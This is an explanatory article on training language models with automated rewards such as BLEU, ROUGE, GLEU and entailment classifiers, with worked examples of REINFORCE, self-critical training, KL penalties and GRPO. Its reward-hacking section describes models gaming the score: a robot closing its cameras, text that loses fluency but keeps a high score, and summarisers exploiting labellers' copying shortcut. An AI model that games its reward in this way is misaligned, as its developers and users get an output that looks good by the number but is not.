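# Automated text scores as training rewards: BLEU, ROUGE and entailment checks before and beside human preference learning

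## What an automated training reward is and where it was first used

An automated training reward is a number that a program computes for a language model's output and that further training tries to raise. Before AI companies began to train models on people's comparisons of outputs, researchers used such numbers to train systems for translation, summarisation and image captioning. The best-known come from BLEU and ROUGE, two formulas that count the words and phrases an output shares with a reference, which is a text written by a person or another model that serves as the right answer for a given input. Later work added classifiers that check whether an output follows from a source document. One early system translated German sentences into English and another turned the opening sentence of a news article into a headline, but these early systems did not follow general instructions.

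### Next-word training and its two faults

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text, and the next step starts from the longer text. The usual way to fit a model to a task is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect inputs with their references and adjust the model so that it gives a high probability to each reference word, given the input and the reference words before it. For a reference w₁, w₂, …, w_T, training lowers the cross-entropy loss:

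L = −[log p(w₁) + log p(w₂ | w₁) + … + log p(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)]

Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, identified two faults in this procedure and named the first one exposure bias. During training, the model predicts each word from the correct preceding words, which the reference supplies. In use, it has no reference and must continue from its own output. For example, if the reference is "the minister resigned on Monday", the model is trained to predict "resigned" after "the minister". If it writes "the ministry" in use, it has to continue from a beginning that may never have appeared in its training examples. The next word is then more likely to be wrong too, and errors accumulate.

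The other fault is that the loss works word by word, while researchers judge the finished text, with BLEU or ROUGE or by reading it. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) later objected in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that the loss does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym. The scores are also not interchangeable. On the headline task, Ranzato and colleagues gave one model ROUGE as its reward, and it reached 5.80 on BLEU (out of 100), below the 8.16 of a model with next-word training alone. A model with BLEU as its reward reached 9.32.

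Developers cannot use BLEU directly as the loss. Ordinary neural network training relies on calculating how the loss changes with each tiny adjustment to the model, but BLEU changes only in jumps, when one word replaces another.

Scheduled sampling, an earlier remedy for exposure bias, keeps the same loss but feeds the model some of its own predictions during training, and more of them as training goes on. The target is still the next word of the reference. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far written "I took a walk", the method trains it to write "walk" again. A reward for the finished text avoids this problem because it doesn't require a particular word to come next.

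The same experiments give a rough idea of how much each fault mattered. In translation, scheduled sampling raised BLEU from 17.74 to 20.12, and training on BLEU did only slightly better, at 20.73. On headlines, scheduled sampling lowered the ROUGE score from 13.01 to 12.18, while training on ROUGE raised it to 16.22. Reducing exposure bias may therefore explain much of the gain in translation, but it can hardly explain the gain on headlines.

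Researchers have since disagreed about how serious exposure bias is. He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, compared how models continued human-written openings with how they continued their own. If exposure bias were very harmful, the human-written openings should have led to much better continuations. They helped somewhat, but the damage from exposure bias was limited and did not seem to grow as the text went on. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, concluded instead that errors do accumulate and that this leads to poor text. They also argued that perplexity, the standard measure of how well a model predicts the next word, does not capture this accumulation.

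The question still matters for models that produce long chains of reasoning. Developers often use distillation, which trains a small "student" model on text from a larger "teacher". *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) tested a student with about four billion parameters and found that its errors accumulated rapidly once it had to continue its own text. *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026) addresses this problem by having the student write the training text itself, as in the early reward methods. The teacher then supplies a target for every token, whereas a reward is one number for the whole text. In the tests of *Backtracking When It Strays*, however, the teacher's predictions also shifted when it worked from the student's text, and they shifted more as the text got longer.

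### Policy, reward and reward hacking

To train on a score for the finished text, Ranzato and colleagues borrowed the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a number and changes its behaviour to get higher numbers. The text-generating model is the policy. Choosing the next token is an action, and the reward is the number that arrives when the text is complete. Training tries to raise the expected reward, the average over everything the policy might write, with each output weighted by its probability:

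expected reward for input x = sum over all outputs y of π(y | x) · r(x, y)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes y when given x, and r(x, y) is the reward for doing so.

Suppose a model has only three possible translations of a sentence, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. The expected reward is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.46. If training moves the probabilities to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the expected reward rises to 0.67, although the translations and their rewards do not change. Real models have too many possible outputs to compute this sum. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ ten-word sequences, so training has to work from samples.

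The reward is only a stand-in for what developers want. Reward hacking means raising the reward without raising the quality it was meant to measure. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats a well-known example from early AI safety research, in which a cleaning robot rewarded for not seeing any mess can earn the reward by closing its cameras. For text, Gehrmann (2025) writes in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that training on word overlap typically produces language that is no longer fluent but still scores highly.

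In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) formally define a stand-in reward as unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected value of the true reward. If any probabilistic policy is allowed, two rewards can meet this condition only if one of them is constant, meaning that it gives everything the same number. Almost any useful score is therefore hackable in principle. The theorem doesn't show how soon or how badly a particular score will fail, which only experiments can settle.

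### Where the reward comes from

The simplest automated reward is a fixed formula that compares the output with a reference. It needs no training and no human judgement at the time of scoring, but it does need at least one reference for every input. This largely explains why the first tasks were ones for which people had already written references. Ranzato and colleagues had about 153,000 sentence pairs from the subtitles of TED talks, some 179,000 news sentences with their headlines, and around 80,000 images with five captions each. Suitable references are harder to provide for open-ended requests. Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *BLEUBERI* that good references for complex tasks can cost even more than human preference judgements, and that an instruction to write something creative has no single right answer.

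Another source of reward is a classifier built for a different task. The main example is a classifier for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. A faithful summary should follow from its article, so *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) rewarded the model according to an NLI classifier's confidence that the article entails the summary. This requires source documents and an existing classifier, but no reference summaries. However, entailment is only one property of a good summary. An article also entails any sentence copied from it, and it can entail a summary too vague to be useful. This reward can't be used where there is no source text, as with a request for a poem.

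The third source is a preference reward model, a network fitted to human comparisons. People pick the best of two or more outputs for the same input, and the network learns to score the preferred output higher. This suits tasks where people can recognise a good answer but can't write a formula for one. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) wrote, as part of their motivation, that "programmatic reward functions are poor proxies for our true goals". The number of human labels needed varies a lot with the task. Ziegler and colleagues got good results from 5,000 comparisons for text in a certain style, but used 60,000 for summarisation.

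Human labels do not eliminate reward hacking. The summarisers that Ziegler and colleagues trained mostly copied whole sentences from the input. The labellers liked the results, but some may have checked for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy, in which case the training exploited this shortcut.

These sources also overlap. *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards* (2017) used an entailment classifier to correct CIDEr, a formula that compares captions with references. Gehrmann goes further and argues that evaluation metrics and reward models do the same job, since both take a text and score its quality. On that view, the practical differences are what a score covers and what data it needs.

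### From translation tuning to general instructions

Training towards an automatic score is older than neural text generation. Earlier statistical translation systems built many candidate translations from stored pairs of phrases and ranked them. *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation* (Neubig and Watanabe, 2016) describes the ranking as a weighted sum of features, such as the probability of the phrase translations, the probability of the resulting word sequence in the target language, and its length. Developers extracted the phrase pairs from hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of sentences, then set the weights on a separate development set of around a thousand sentences.

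Och (2003), in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, set those weights to the values whose top-ranked candidates scored best on the evaluation measure itself over the whole development set. As an invented example, suppose candidate A has 0.8 for phrase probability and 0.3 for fluency, and candidate B has 0.6 and 0.7. With a weight of 1 on phrase probability and w on fluency, A scores 0.8 + 0.3w and B scores 0.6 + 0.7w, so B ranks first once w passes 0.5. If B is closer to the reference, BLEU jumps at that point and stays flat on either side. A search can look for such jumps directly when there are only a handful of weights, but a neural network has far too many parameters for this.

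*Beyond BLEU* (2019) calls Och's work seminal in training translation systems for particular evaluation measures. It also reports that later research found the measures that work best for training are not necessarily the best for evaluation, which matters for every later reward.

In 2015 researchers extended training on automated scores to neural systems. Ranzato and colleagues trained on BLEU and ROUGE with an algorithm called MIXER, which moves gradually from next-word training to reinforcement learning. Within weeks, *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) presented another way to train a neural translation system directly on an evaluation metric. Over the next few years researchers applied both kinds of method to translation, captioning and summarisation.

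Preference learning for deep networks began outside text, with Atari games and simulated robots. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long, asked which was better, and fitted a reward function to the answers. About an hour of human time was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task with no obvious reward formula. Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to pretrained language models in 2019. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used 64,832 comparisons to train summarisers of Reddit posts. In 2022, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended the method to a broad range of written instructions in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*.

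Researchers continued to use automated scores as rewards after preference learning was extended to general instructions in 2022. Roit and colleagues published the strongest results with entailment rewards in 2023. Research on automated scores and research on preference learning had little contact. Gehrmann analysed citations in papers on evaluation metrics and on reward models from 2021 to 2025 and found that fewer than 10% went from one field to the other. In 2025, Chang and colleagues returned to BLEU, this time as a reward for following general instructions, when strong language models could write the references.

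## How BLEU, GLEU and ROUGE score one output

BLEU, ROUGE and GLEU all count the n-grams that an output shares with its reference. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. For example, "risk of stroke" contains three 1-grams, two 2-grams ("risk of" and "of stroke") and one 3-gram. The formulas differ mainly in what they divide the count by and how they combine the results for different values of n.

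Suppose the reference is a sentence about a clinical trial and a model has produced two candidate outputs:

- Reference: "the drug did not reduce the risk of stroke"
- Output A: "the drug did reduce the risk of stroke"
- Output B: "stroke was just as likely with the medicine"

Output A contradicts the reference and output B agrees with it, but A shares ten times as many n-grams with it:

| n | n-grams in the reference | A: matches / n-grams in output | B: matches / n-grams in output |
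|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8/8 | 2/8 |
| 2 | 8 | 6/7 | 0/7 |
| 3 | 7 | 4/6 | 0/6 |
| 4 | 6 | 2/5 | 0/5 |
| Total | 30 | 20/26 | 2/26 |

### BLEU

Papineni and colleagues at IBM published BLEU in 2002 as a cheap way to evaluate translation systems. It starts from precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

pₙ = matching n-grams in the output / all n-grams in the output

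A model could get perfect 1-gram precision by writing "the the the the", so BLEU clips the count of each n-gram to the number of times it occurs in the reference. Google Cloud's *The BLEU translation quality metric* gives the example of "the the the cat mat", with "the cat is on the mat" as the reference. All five words occur in the reference, but the reference has "the" only twice. The third "the" is not counted, so precision is 4/5.

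BLEU takes the geometric mean of the four precisions and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference, otherwise exp(1 − r/c)

Here r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the output. Without the penalty, a model could score 1 by writing only "the drug did not", because all of its n-grams are in the reference. With the penalty, this output scores exp(1 − 9/4), or 0.29.

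For output A, the geometric mean is (1 × 0.857 × 0.667 × 0.4)^(1/4) = 0.69. The output is one word shorter than the reference, so the penalty is exp(1 − 9/8) = 0.88, and BLEU is 0.61. Output B has no matching 2-grams, 3-grams or 4-grams, so three of its precisions are zero and its BLEU is zero. Google Cloud's rough guide for interpreting BLEU describes scores above 60% as "quality often better than human". The guide is for scores over a whole test set and can badly mislead when applied to one sentence, as it does for output A.

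A sentence can have many correct translations, so BLEU allows several references. An n-gram may match any of them, clipping limits its count to the highest in any single reference, and the brevity penalty uses the reference closest in length. Boyd-Graber's *RL for Machine Translation* lists ten English translations of one Chinese sentence, including "Israeli officials are responsible for airport security" and "Israel is in charge of the security at this airport". These two share only the words "airport" and "security" and have no 2-gram in common, so if either were the only reference, the other would score zero.

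Extra references give a good output more chances to match, but they make the score less specific. *Quality expectations of machine translation* (2018) describes an earlier argument that matches can combine in so many ways that millions of variants of one translation receive the same BLEU score. Human judges are unlikely to find all these variants equally good.

### ROUGE and GLEU

ROUGE, which dates from 2004, is the usual score for summaries. It emphasises recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the output contains:

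ROUGE-N = matching n-grams / all n-grams in the reference

Output A scores 8/9 (0.89) on ROUGE-1 and 6/8 (0.75) on ROUGE-2. Output B scores 0.22 and 0. Recall suits a summary, which should cover the main points, but it never falls when a model adds words. A reward based on recall alone therefore encourages long outputs, so developers often combine recall with precision.

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If its length is L, recall is L/r and precision is L/c. The version that weights them equally is:

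ROUGE-L = 2L / (r + c)

Output A is the reference with one word deleted, so L is 8 and the score is 16/17, or 0.94. Output B contains "stroke" and "the" in the wrong order, so L is 1 and the score is 0.12.

GLEU came from an attempt to train a translation system by reinforcement learning. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, found BLEU unsuitable as a reward for single sentences and devised a simpler score. They pooled all n-grams of one to four tokens into a single count, then took the smaller of precision and recall:

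GLEU = min(matches / n-grams in the output, matches / n-grams in the reference)

For output A, precision is 20/26 and recall is 20/30, so GLEU is 0.67. For output B, they are 2/26 and 2/30, so GLEU is 0.07. GLEU needs no brevity penalty because short outputs already have low recall. It also adds the counts for different n-gram lengths, whereas BLEU multiplies the precisions, so having no matching 4-grams lowers GLEU without reducing it to zero. Wu and colleagues found that GLEU correlated well with BLEU on whole test sets. However, GLEU still gives the false sentence ten times the reward of the true one.

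### Zero scores and smoothing

The zeros are a side effect of scoring single outputs with BLEU, which was designed for whole test sets. BLEU adds up the matches from all the sentences before it divides, and in a large set at least one 4-gram will almost certainly match. If outputs A and B made up a test set, its 4-gram precision would be 2/10 and its BLEU 0.32, even though B alone scores zero.

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each output. Filipek (2025), in *TensorBLEU*, explains that a single score for a whole batch gives only a weak, averaged signal because it doesn't show which outputs were good. But when plain BLEU is computed for each output, many outputs of very different quality score zero. In an example from Google Cloud, the reference is "The NASA Opportunity rover is battling a massive dust storm on Mars." The output "The Opportunity rover is combating a big sandstorm on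 Mars." matches on 8 of its 11 tokens (the full stop counts as one) but on no 4-gram, so it scores zero, as complete nonsense would, and training on these scores would not favor the sensible translation.

Smoothing replaces the zeros with small positive numbers. Chen and Cherry (2014) compared seven ways of doing this in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*. One replaces each zero match count with a small value, which they set to 0.1. Another adds 1 to both the matches and the totals for 2-grams, 3-grams and 4-grams. The choice is somewhat arbitrary and can change the reward a lot. Output B gets 0.03 with the first method and 0.15 with the second, while output A gets 0.61 and 0.66. A's score is therefore about 21 times B's with the first method but less than five times B's with the second.

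Chen and Cherry then checked how often sentence-level BLEU matched people's judgments about which of two translations was better. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the score always agrees with people and 0 if it agrees and disagrees equally often. For translation into English, τ was 0.165 without smoothing and between 0.224 and 0.236 with it. Smoothing therefore raised agreement from about 58% of pairs to at most 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Breaking ties helps a little, but BLEU is still a poor measure of the quality of single sentences.

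Smoothing mattered even less when Chen and Cherry used the scores to tune phrase-based translation systems. With a small set of features, the seven methods and unsmoothed BLEU all produced systems of similar quality. With nearly 7,000 features, some methods helped on some test sets, but on one set unsmoothed BLEU beat every smoothed version. These systems chose among the 100 best candidates for each sentence, and those candidates probably shared many n-grams with the reference. Zeros should be more common when a model answers an open-ended request. Chang and colleagues smoothed BLEU when they used it as a reward for following general instructions.

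The score also depends on how the text is split into tokens. For published results, researchers use standard tools that split text the same way, so that scores from different systems are comparable. During training, only comparisons between outputs of the same model matter. Filipek therefore counts n-grams in the model's own tokens, on the graphics processor used for training. This cut the time to score 256 outputs of 1,024 tokens each from 764 to 19 milliseconds.

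### What the counts miss and what they catch

Output B is an easy target for criticism because it shares almost no wording with the reference. But the formulas also fail on a correct output that changes a single word. Output C, "the drug did not lower the risk of stroke", replaces "reduce" with a synonym:

| Output | BLEU | GLEU | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "the drug did reduce the risk of stroke" (false) | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
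| B: "stroke was just as likely with the medicine" (true) | 0 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.12 |
| C: "the drug did not lower the risk of stroke" (true) | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Output C scores slightly lower than the false sentence on BLEU and ROUGE-L, and no higher on the others. The formulas treat all words alike, so dropping "not" lowers the score no more than swapping one verb for another. Google Cloud makes the same point about names, noting that leaving out "a" lowers the score as much as writing "ESA" for "NASA".

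Tests on real text show similar weaknesses. *It's not a Non-Issue* (2020) compared human and automatic rankings of translation systems, separately for sentences with and without negation. BLEU was the least suitable of three automatic scores for the sentences with negation. *Towards Neural Similarity Evaluators* (Kané, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2019) compared automatic scores with human ratings of how similar two sentences were in meaning. The correlation was 0.31 for BLEU and 0.47 for ROUGE. A neural network reached 0.92, but it had been trained on data from the same benchmark.

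These scores can also miss differences in meaning that come from word order. "The senator criticised the minister" and "the minister criticised the senator" contain the same words and share most of their 2-grams. *BERTScore* (2019) tested automatic scores on sentence pairs that researchers had built by swapping words. Most of the scores did little better than chance at telling paraphrases from pairs with different meanings.

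None of these formulas uses the source text. If the reference contains a mistake, or a detail missing from the source, the model gets a higher reward for repeating it. If the model adds a correct detail the reference leaves out, its precision falls. Training on an n-gram reward therefore can't make a model more accurate than its references, except by accident.

The counts do reflect some useful properties of an output, including its length. They are also higher when the names, numbers and formatting are right, because these usually have only one or two acceptable forms. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a user asked for the world population in 2000, once in Ukrainian and once in English. The response with the correct figure of 6.1 billion scored 0.18 on BLEU, and one with a wrong figure scored 0.10. The matching n-grams included the number and the labels for the two languages.

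This works less well when a correct answer can be written in many ways, which is probably why BLEU did poorly on mathematics in the tests by Chang and colleagues. BLEU also agreed less with users' preferences when the references were much longer than the responses, perhaps because the many unmatched n-grams obscured the useful differences.

### Ranking systems and ranking outputs

Researchers relied on BLEU for so long despite these faults because they mainly used it to compare systems over a whole test set. A system that translates well will sometimes lose points for an unusual synonym, but so will its competitors, and over thousands of sentences many of these errors cancel out.

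Scores are harder to use in training, because the model writes one or more outputs for the same input and the reward has to show which are better. Random errors in the score may still average out over many training steps, but systematic ones do not. If a score regularly undervalues paraphrases, training will push the model towards the reference's wording.

BLEU is much worse at scoring single outputs than at comparing systems. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (2019) cites results from the 2018 round of WMT, the main annual competition in machine translation. For translation into English, BLEU's correlation with human judgements was above 0.9 for whole systems but below 0.5 for single segments (sentences or short passages). *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a large study of human evaluation, also found much lower correlations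 for segments than for systems.

Even a segment-level correlation can overstate how useful a score is for training. If researchers pool the translations of all segments, a score can correlate well partly by giving low marks to segments that are hard to translate, which doesn't help in choosing between two translations of the same segment. One of the statistics in *Experts, Errors, and Context* avoids this problem by ranking the translations of each segment separately, which is closer to what training requires.

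The 2024 WMT results are even less favourable to BLEU. According to *MetaMetrics-MT* (2024), BLEU had an accuracy of 0.663 in ranking systems and 0.515 in ranking translations of a segment. The organisers also included a control that uses only the reference, so it gives every translation of the same sentence the same score. Its accuracy was 0.510 for systems and 0.515 for segments. BLEU was clearly better than the control at ranking systems, but no better at ranking individual translations.

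How closely automatic scores match human judgements also depends on the quality of the outputs. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) discusses WMT results in which leading automatic scores had correlations of up to 0.9 with human judgements across a large group of systems, but much lower ones among the few best. The same paper also cites research on single sentences, which found that automatic scores were better at telling good translations apart than bad ones. These conflicting findings leave it unclear whether a reward based on such scores becomes less reliable as the model improves.

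References still seem useful for judging single outputs. Lavie (2025) reports in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that large language models did well at ranking systems, but baseline scores that use a reference did better on individual segments. BLEU's weakness may therefore come more from counting n-grams than from comparing an output with a reference.

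BLEU worked well for tuning the older statistical systems, even though it agrees only weakly with people's judgments. Chen and Cherry note that many other scores agree with people more closely, but also cite a 2010 study in which people gave the highest ratings to systems tuned on BLEU.

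## How a score without a gradient trains a model

BLEU changes only in jumps, but the probability that a model writes a given sentence changes smoothly as training adjusts the model. Reinforcement learning therefore adjusts these probabilities so that the model writes high-scoring sentences more often.

### The REINFORCE update

For one input, the expected reward J is the sum of π(y) · r(y) over all possible outputs y. Only the probabilities π(y) depend on the model's parameters, so the gradient (the direction in which small adjustments raise J fastest) is:

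∇J = sum over all y of r(y) · ∇π(y)

This sum is still too long to compute. However, ∇π(y) equals π(y) · ∇log π(y), which turns the sum into an average over the outputs that the model writes:

∇J = average over sampled y of r(y) · ∇log π(y)

The model writes an output, a program scores it, and training adjusts the parameters to make that output more likely, in proportion to its score. Averaged over many samples, these adjustments estimate the gradient of the model's average score. Ronald Williams published this method in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. The calculation never differentiates the reward, so any program that returns a number can provide it.

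The log probability of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the same score multiplies the update for every token. Ranzato and colleagues note that the result is almost identical to a supervised update. The word the model sampled replaces the reference word as the target, and the reward sets the size of the step. The method cannot identify which words earned the score, so if one word in a nine-word sentence is wrong, all nine receive the same weight.

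Another difficulty is that BLEU and ROUGE are never negative, so training pushes up the probability of every sampled output, including the bad ones. Good outputs get a bigger push, and because probabilities must add up to 1, bad ones become less likely on average. A single step can still make a bad output more likely. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b, such as the average reward, so that the weight becomes r(y) − b and outputs that score below the baseline become less likely.

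Take the earlier example of three possible translations, with an expected reward of 0.46. Suppose the model stores one adjustable number for each translation and converts these numbers into probabilities with the usual softmax function. The table shows how one training step changes the number for the worst translation, before multiplication by the step size:

| Sampled translation | Probability | Reward | Change without a baseline | Change with a baseline of 0.46 |
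|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.10 | −0.13 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.30 | −0.07 |
| Best | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.45 | −0.22 |
| Average | | 0.46 | −0.13 | −0.13 |

Both versions lower the worst translation by 0.13 on average. But without the baseline, half of all steps raise it and step sizes vary much more, so training needs more samples to find the right direction.

Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, give the short proof that a baseline b does not change the average gradient if it does not depend on the sampled output. The baseline contributes b times the sum of ∇π(y) over all outputs, and that sum is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1. Ranzato and colleagues trained a small linear model to predict the reward from the network's internal state and used its prediction as the baseline.

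### MIXER and the supervised start

REINFORCE trains a model only on text the model itself generates. A model with random parameters and a vocabulary of 10,000 words generates nonsense, nearly all of which scores zero, so there is almost nothing to learn from. Ranzato and colleagues tried starting from random parameters and never got training to converge "within a reasonable amount of time".

Their algorithm, MIXER, starts from a model that can already write plausible text and hands over to the reward gradually:

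1. Train the model on the references with ordinary next-word prediction. This took 20 epochs (passes through the data) for headlines and captions and 25 for translation.
2. Train for five more epochs with each text split in two. The reference supplies everything except the last few tokens, and the ordinary loss applies only to this first part. The model writes the last two tokens itself (three in translation), a program scores the completed text, and REINFORCE updates the model on those tokens.
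3. Move the split two or three tokens towards the beginning and train for another five epochs.
4. Repeat until the model writes the whole text and the reward applies to every token.

The supervised stage narrows the search. According to Ranzato and colleagues, a random model in effect chooses among about 10,000 words at each step, while a trained one chooses among about 50. The gradual split narrows the search further, because in the early rounds the model only has to finish a text that is correct so far. Headlines had at most 15 words, so the split reached the beginning after seven or eight rounds.

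Ranzato and colleagues considered both the supervised start and the gradual schedule essential, and reported that mixing the two losses without the schedule was not enough to train a model from a random start. Rennie and colleagues at first used a similar schedule for captions but later found that it made little or no difference. After supervised training, they could apply the reward to whole captions at once. The supervised start has proved much harder to do without. In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) expected all the methods they tested to fail from scratch, because a random model would never sample a translation with a reward above zero.

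One drawback of starting from a trained model is that it mostly samples outputs to which it already assigns high probability. If a good translation has a very low probability, the model almost never samples it and so almost never receives a reward for it.

### Self-critical training

A learned baseline is one more model to fit, and its predictions can be poor. Rennie and colleagues replaced it with the reward of the model's own best guess. For each input, the model produces a sampled output, choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities, and a greedy output, taking the most likely token at every step. The weight for the update is:

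weight = r(sampled output) − r(greedy output)

Training makes the sample more likely if it scores higher than the greedy output and less likely if it scores lower. This requires only one extra pass through the model, and it compares each sample with what the system would produce in use. In one comparison on captions, the CIDEr score was 90.9 after supervised training, 104.9 with MIXER and 106.3 with the self-critical baseline. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on the score, and relatively little from the choice of baseline.

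With a flawed reward, this method can make a true sentence less likely. In the stroke example, suppose the reward is GLEU and the model's greedy output is A, the false sentence "the drug did reduce the risk of stroke". The model then samples B, the true paraphrase "stroke was just as likely with the medicine". The weight is 0.07 − 0.67 = −0.60, so training lowers the probability of B.

Output C, "the drug did not lower the risk of stroke", corrects the error, but its GLEU score is also 0.67, so its weight is exactly zero and the model learns nothing from it. If the model samples the reference itself, the weight is 1 − 0.67 = +0.33. In this example, then, training can correct the mistake only by moving the model towards the reference's wording.

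In *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, Luo (2020) changed the baseline again and reported better results without extra computation. *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) describes a system that generates several captions for each image and uses their mean reward as the baseline. Training for reasoning models now relies on much the same idea.

### Minimum risk training

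Shen and colleagues approached the problem from the older tradition of tuning statistical translation systems. "Risk" is the expected loss, and they used the negative of smoothed sentence-level BLEU as the loss, so minimising risk means maximising expected reward. The difference lies in the estimate. Their method samples many translations of a sentence, removes duplicates, adds the reference, and treats this set as if it contained every possible output. Each translation gets a rescaled probability:

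Q(y) = P(y)^α / sum of P(y′)^α over all y′ in the set

Training then raises the average reward under Q. Shen and colleagues found that 100 samples worked well and that more brought no significant improvement.

The exponent α controls how much the model's existing preferences count. If a set contains two translations with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001, their shares are 91% and 9% with α = 1. With α = 0.005, a common setting in this literature, the shares are 50.3% and 49.7%, so the less likely translation counts almost as much as the more likely one.

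Since the shares add up to 1, one translation's share can rise only if another's falls. In the resulting minimum risk training update, the weight of each translation depends on its reward minus the average reward of the set, which acts as a built-in baseline.

Choshen, Fox and colleagues proved in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) that minimum risk training doesn't maximise the expected reward. In their counterexample, a toy model with one parameter and three possible outputs, the best value of the parameter is 0.25, but training with two samples at a time settles at about 0.295. This bias lowers the expected reward only slightly, from 0.563 to 0.560. The proof removes a theoretical guarantee, but it doesn't show that the method works badly, and the method has often done well in practice.

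### Mixed losses and the KL penalty

All of these methods raise whatever score the developer chooses, even where that score is a poor measure of quality. Researchers have limited the damage mainly by continuing to train on reference texts and by penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point.

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used the continued supervision. They trained summarisers with the self-critical method and ROUGE as the reward, but expected that a model could raise ROUGE without becoming more readable. Next-word training rewards fluent text, so they combined the two losses:

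L = γ · L(reward) + (1 − γ) · L(supervised)

They set γ to 0.9984. This mainly corrects for the different sizes of the two losses, so the supervised loss still influences training despite its small weight. The supervised loss adds up a term for every word of the reference. The reward loss multiplies a similar sum by the difference between two ROUGE scores, which is often small and can have either sign. Human raters found the summaries from the mixed loss much more readable than those from the reward alone. Wu and colleagues had already used a similar mixture for Google's translation system.

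The other safeguard is the KL penalty, which takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Ziegler and colleagues kept a frozen copy of the starting model, ρ, and replaced the reward with:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))

Suppose training has made an output a thousand times more likely than it was under the starting model. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.69. That is more than the difference in GLEU between outputs A and B in the stroke example. If the model writes an output no more often than before, there is no penalty.

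With this penalty, the best possible policy gives each output a probability proportional to ρ(y) · exp(r(y)/β), instead of writing the highest-scoring output every time. In the example with three translations, the starting probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 0.5, the best policy changes them to 0.25, 0.34 and 0.41. With β = 0.1, it changes them to 0.002, 0.07 and 0.93. Without a penalty, the highest-scoring translation has a probability of 1.

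*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets this formula as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as new evidence. On this view, the penalty is part of the goal, not just a technical precaution, because it keeps the model from producing only a few high-scoring outputs.

Ziegler and colleagues also tested the KL penalty on an automated reward, a classifier that detected whether a text sounded positive. They expected unconstrained training on this reward to produce incoherent text. When they let the policy move further from the starting model, it reached higher rewards, but its text became less natural. The penalty therefore limits how much training on a bad reward changes the model, but it doesn't improve the reward itself.

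Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β could end up at quite different distances from the starting model. In some experiments, they therefore set a target distance and adjusted β automatically, by up to 2% per step, to stay near it.

The mixed loss needs references throughout training, while the KL penalty needs only a copy of the starting model. This makes the penalty more useful for rewards that do not use references, such as entailment scores and preference reward models.

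### GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is now a common way to train models on automated rewards, especially for mathematics. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024. For each input, the model writes a group of outputs and a program scores them all. The weight of output i, which researchers call its advantage, is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

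In the stroke example, a group of four outputs might contain A, B, C and an exact copy of the reference. Their GLEU scores are 0.67, 0.07, 0.67 and 1, with a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.34. The advantages are +0.20, −1.58, +0.20 and +1.19. Even with a newer algorithm, training on this flawed reward makes the false sentence A and the true sentence C more likely by the same amount, and strongly discourages the true paraphrase B.

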